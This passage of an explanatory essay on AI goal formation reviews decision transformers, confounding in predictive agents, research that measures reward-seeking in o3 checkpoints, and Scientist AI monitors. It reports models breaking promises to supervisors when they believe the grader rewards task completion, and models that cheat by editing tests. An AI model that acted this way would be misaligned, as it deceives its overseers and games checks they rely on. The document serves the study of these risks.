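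The prediction about self-knowledge is plausible, but a drive to change the world doesn't follow from feedback alone. Suppose people use a certain word in 10% of articles and a model uses it in 20%. If the model writes 30% of the next training set and people's habits don't change, the word appears in 13% of the set. A new model that matches this rate will use the word in 13% of its articles, and its successor in 10.9%. The feedback moves the model's rate towards people's. If people copied the model's style, the two rates might meet somewhere in between, but the model still wouldn't have learned to spread the word in order to predict better. Learning to do that requires training that strengthens outputs because of their later effects, as with the newspaper's forecasts of bank runs. Continuous updating could do this if it treated users' responses as a reward.

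### Playing to win by predicting a win

A decision transformer is a predictor that its users turn into an agent. Its developers train it on records of games, each labelled with its result. To make it play, a user supplies the label for a win, and the model predicts the moves that follow. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a similar description of active inference from Millidge and colleagues.

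*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method has faults that better prediction can't remove. One is confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. Suppose an expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and always trades at a profit. The records show the trades and the profits but not what the expert knew. A model trained on them correctly learns that the expert profits after buying and also after selling. When the model chooses its own trades, it still predicts a profit every time but makes one only half the time. It treats its own decision to buy as evidence that the price will rise, which was true only of the expert's decision.

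The same thing can happen in conversation. A model that can't identify a research paper's author may guess "Maxwell", then continue as if someone who knew the answer had written that name, and repeat it with confidence. This resembles the suggestion that GPT-4o-mini consumed ever larger amounts because it was continuing its own earlier answers.

Douglas and colleagues reproduced the fault with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. In the training records, experts who knew the code set the switches correctly. Ten positions in the code were the same in every game and five were random, so the model could learn only the ten. After setting the other five, it predicted that the lock would open, because the lock had always opened for the experts. The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. This mostly improved the model's predictions. The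 KL divergence between the true chance of an open lock and the model's prediction fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The other fault concerns the model's own later choices. In a card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the training records come from players who choose at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of their games, because they usually pick a heart later. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, and a model told to predict a winning game opens with a heart two-thirds of the time.

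Yet if this model did open with a diamond, it would go on to play two more, since no other continuation wins. Its opening reflects the mistakes of the players it learned from. This is the walkway and the chest again, and the remedy is to retrain the model on the games that it wins itself. Working through the card game gives these figures:

| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
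| Model told to predict a win | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games of fixed length that end in either success or failure, repeating this process leads to optimal play, provided the first model gives every possible move some probability. They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and tested it against an opponent that moved at random. When it moved first, the model scored 0.57 without a label and 0.71 with the label for a win, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83, but it still failed to win many games against a very weak opponent.

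The model in the card game learns entirely by prediction. It improves because someone keeps only the winning games, which amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. So a system can learn to pursue a goal well through prediction, but only if something other than predictive accuracy determines what it learns to predict.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to do what its developers want, or to do whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the latter "reward-seeking". The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

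Their method changes what the model believes. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief, including memos, style guides and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it thinks the grader prefers, the model prioritises the grader over the users. The documents describe what people and graders like but never how AI models behave, so they give the copies no behaviour to imitate.

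Højmark and colleagues had to include two parties with opposite tastes because telling a model about only one gave misleading results. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership supported EU law, and started using list comprehensions.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified which group a version had been trained to please. However, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had not fully overcome that.

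They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. Results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, every preference should have strengthened, so that explanation is unlikely. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

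Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
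|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second at the early checkpoint, and nearly 70 times as high at the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents as it did under the first belief, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed when it learned that honesty would score well. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave a similar pattern.

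Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

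The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This negative result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. But their evidence for an increase during training is also limited, because it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

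### A new target or a reweighting of old behaviour

These results could mean that reinforcement learning gave o3 a target that prediction had not. More modestly, they could mean that it only made some predicted behaviour more common. Pretraining text includes writing by people trying to please an examiner, so a base model can already imitate them.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the reweighting is exact. The developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, and the best possible result is then:

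new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(reward / penalty weight)

Douglas and colleagues note that this is equivalent to control as inference. The training only reweights the model's original answers, but it can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its answers before training, cheating earns a reward of 1, honesty earns 0, and the penalty weight is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of cheating by about 22,000, so the trained model cheats in 99.6% of its answers.

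Training on unfamiliar problems seems to do more than reweight what the base model already produces. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the odd, apparently nonsensical language that appears in some models' written reasoning after reinforcement learning. In Koller's experiments, this language appeared when the task was new and researchers could not get the required behaviour from the base model. Koller also proves that reinforcement learning allows the drift to continue without limit, whereas fine-tuning on example answers does not. Calling the result a reweighting explains little about where a passage came from if its original probability was one in 10³⁰, although the term is still technically correct because a language model usually gives every sequence of tokens some probability.

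Whether a model has a new target also depends on how it behaves when its beliefs change. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing models by their cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence a model's actions and can gain or lose influence in training. One pattern might be "if there is rubbish in view, pick it up", and another "work out what the grader wants, then do it". New information about the grader would change the behaviour produced by the second pattern but not by the first. The late o3 checkpoint responded strongly to such information, so it had a target in the ordinary sense, even if training produced that target by strengthening an existing pattern.

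Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks grader approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its program.

A model's tendencies before reinforcement learning probably have a large effect on its behaviour afterwards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which early advantages grow during training. That would fit the results for gpt-oss-120b, which favoured the grader by 33 points before Redwood's training and by far more afterwards. However, these results don't cleanly compare prediction with reinforcement learning, because OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning on the original model.

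Varied training could make reward-seeking common even if it starts out rare. Working out what the grader will reward can help with any task, unlike a narrow skill such as fixing one kind of bug. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour reward-seeking because more situations reinforce it. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely an AI is to reason about the grader at the start, the more diverse the training must be for that reasoning to take over. This threshold is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

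Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test whether varied training favours reward-seeking. If it does, developers can't assume that a wider range of tasks will teach a model what they intended.

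### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and colleagues want to build an AI system that only makes predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and few ways to act. They also want it to explain its predictions so that people can question each step. They accept that agent-like behaviour could still arise in subtle ways.

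*AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the predictor supervises other systems. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chance of harm, and separate safety rules then allow the patch, block it or ask a person to approve it. The design relies on two ideas to keep goals out of the predictor. "Consequence-invariant training" is meant to stop the effects of a prediction from influencing what the predictor learns, for example by comparing forecasts with recorded answers. "Epistemic contextualisation" separates what people say from what is true, so the predictor could learn that a salesman called a product safe without concluding that it is safe or adopting his wish to sell it.

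These measures address the incentive to manipulate, but confounding could still mislead the predictor. If its records contain only patches that careful engineers tested before installing, it will predict that the agent's untested patch is safe too. The predictor would need to account for why the engineers installed each patch, just as the model in the trading example needed to account for why the expert bought. Tests of a Scientist AI should therefore include actions that no careful person would have taken.

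A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has them. Decision transformers play to win once they are given a label for success, and someone could likewise ask a Scientist AI which plan would most probably achieve a harmful aim. Even when a Scientist AI is used as intended, its forecast doesn't determine whether to install a software patch. If it predicts a 2% chance that the patch will lose customer data, a rule that blocks any risk above 1% would stop the patch, but a 5% limit would allow it. The choice of rule depends on how much people value the data and the patch.

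Competition could also affect how predictors are trained. A company that wanted better forecasts might let the predictor reason at length and reward it for accurate results. This would not necessarily give it an incentive to influence events, since it could be trained on questions about the past whose outcomes are already known. But the o3 results suggest that the predictor might start working out what its grader accepts, a serious fault in a system meant to report what is true.

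The opposite approach would be to build an AI's goals out of predictions, in the hope of making its values safer. An AI that learned from the people around it might come to expect honest and considerate behaviour, apply that expectation to itself and act to make it true. But an accurate predictor also learns to expect lies and cruelty wherever they are common. Similarly, the simulated agents that learned their preferences from experience came to seek out obstacles because they had met them often. To avoid this, developers would have to choose which expectations the AI applies to itself and keeps fixed, and they would need a standard other than accuracy to make that choice.
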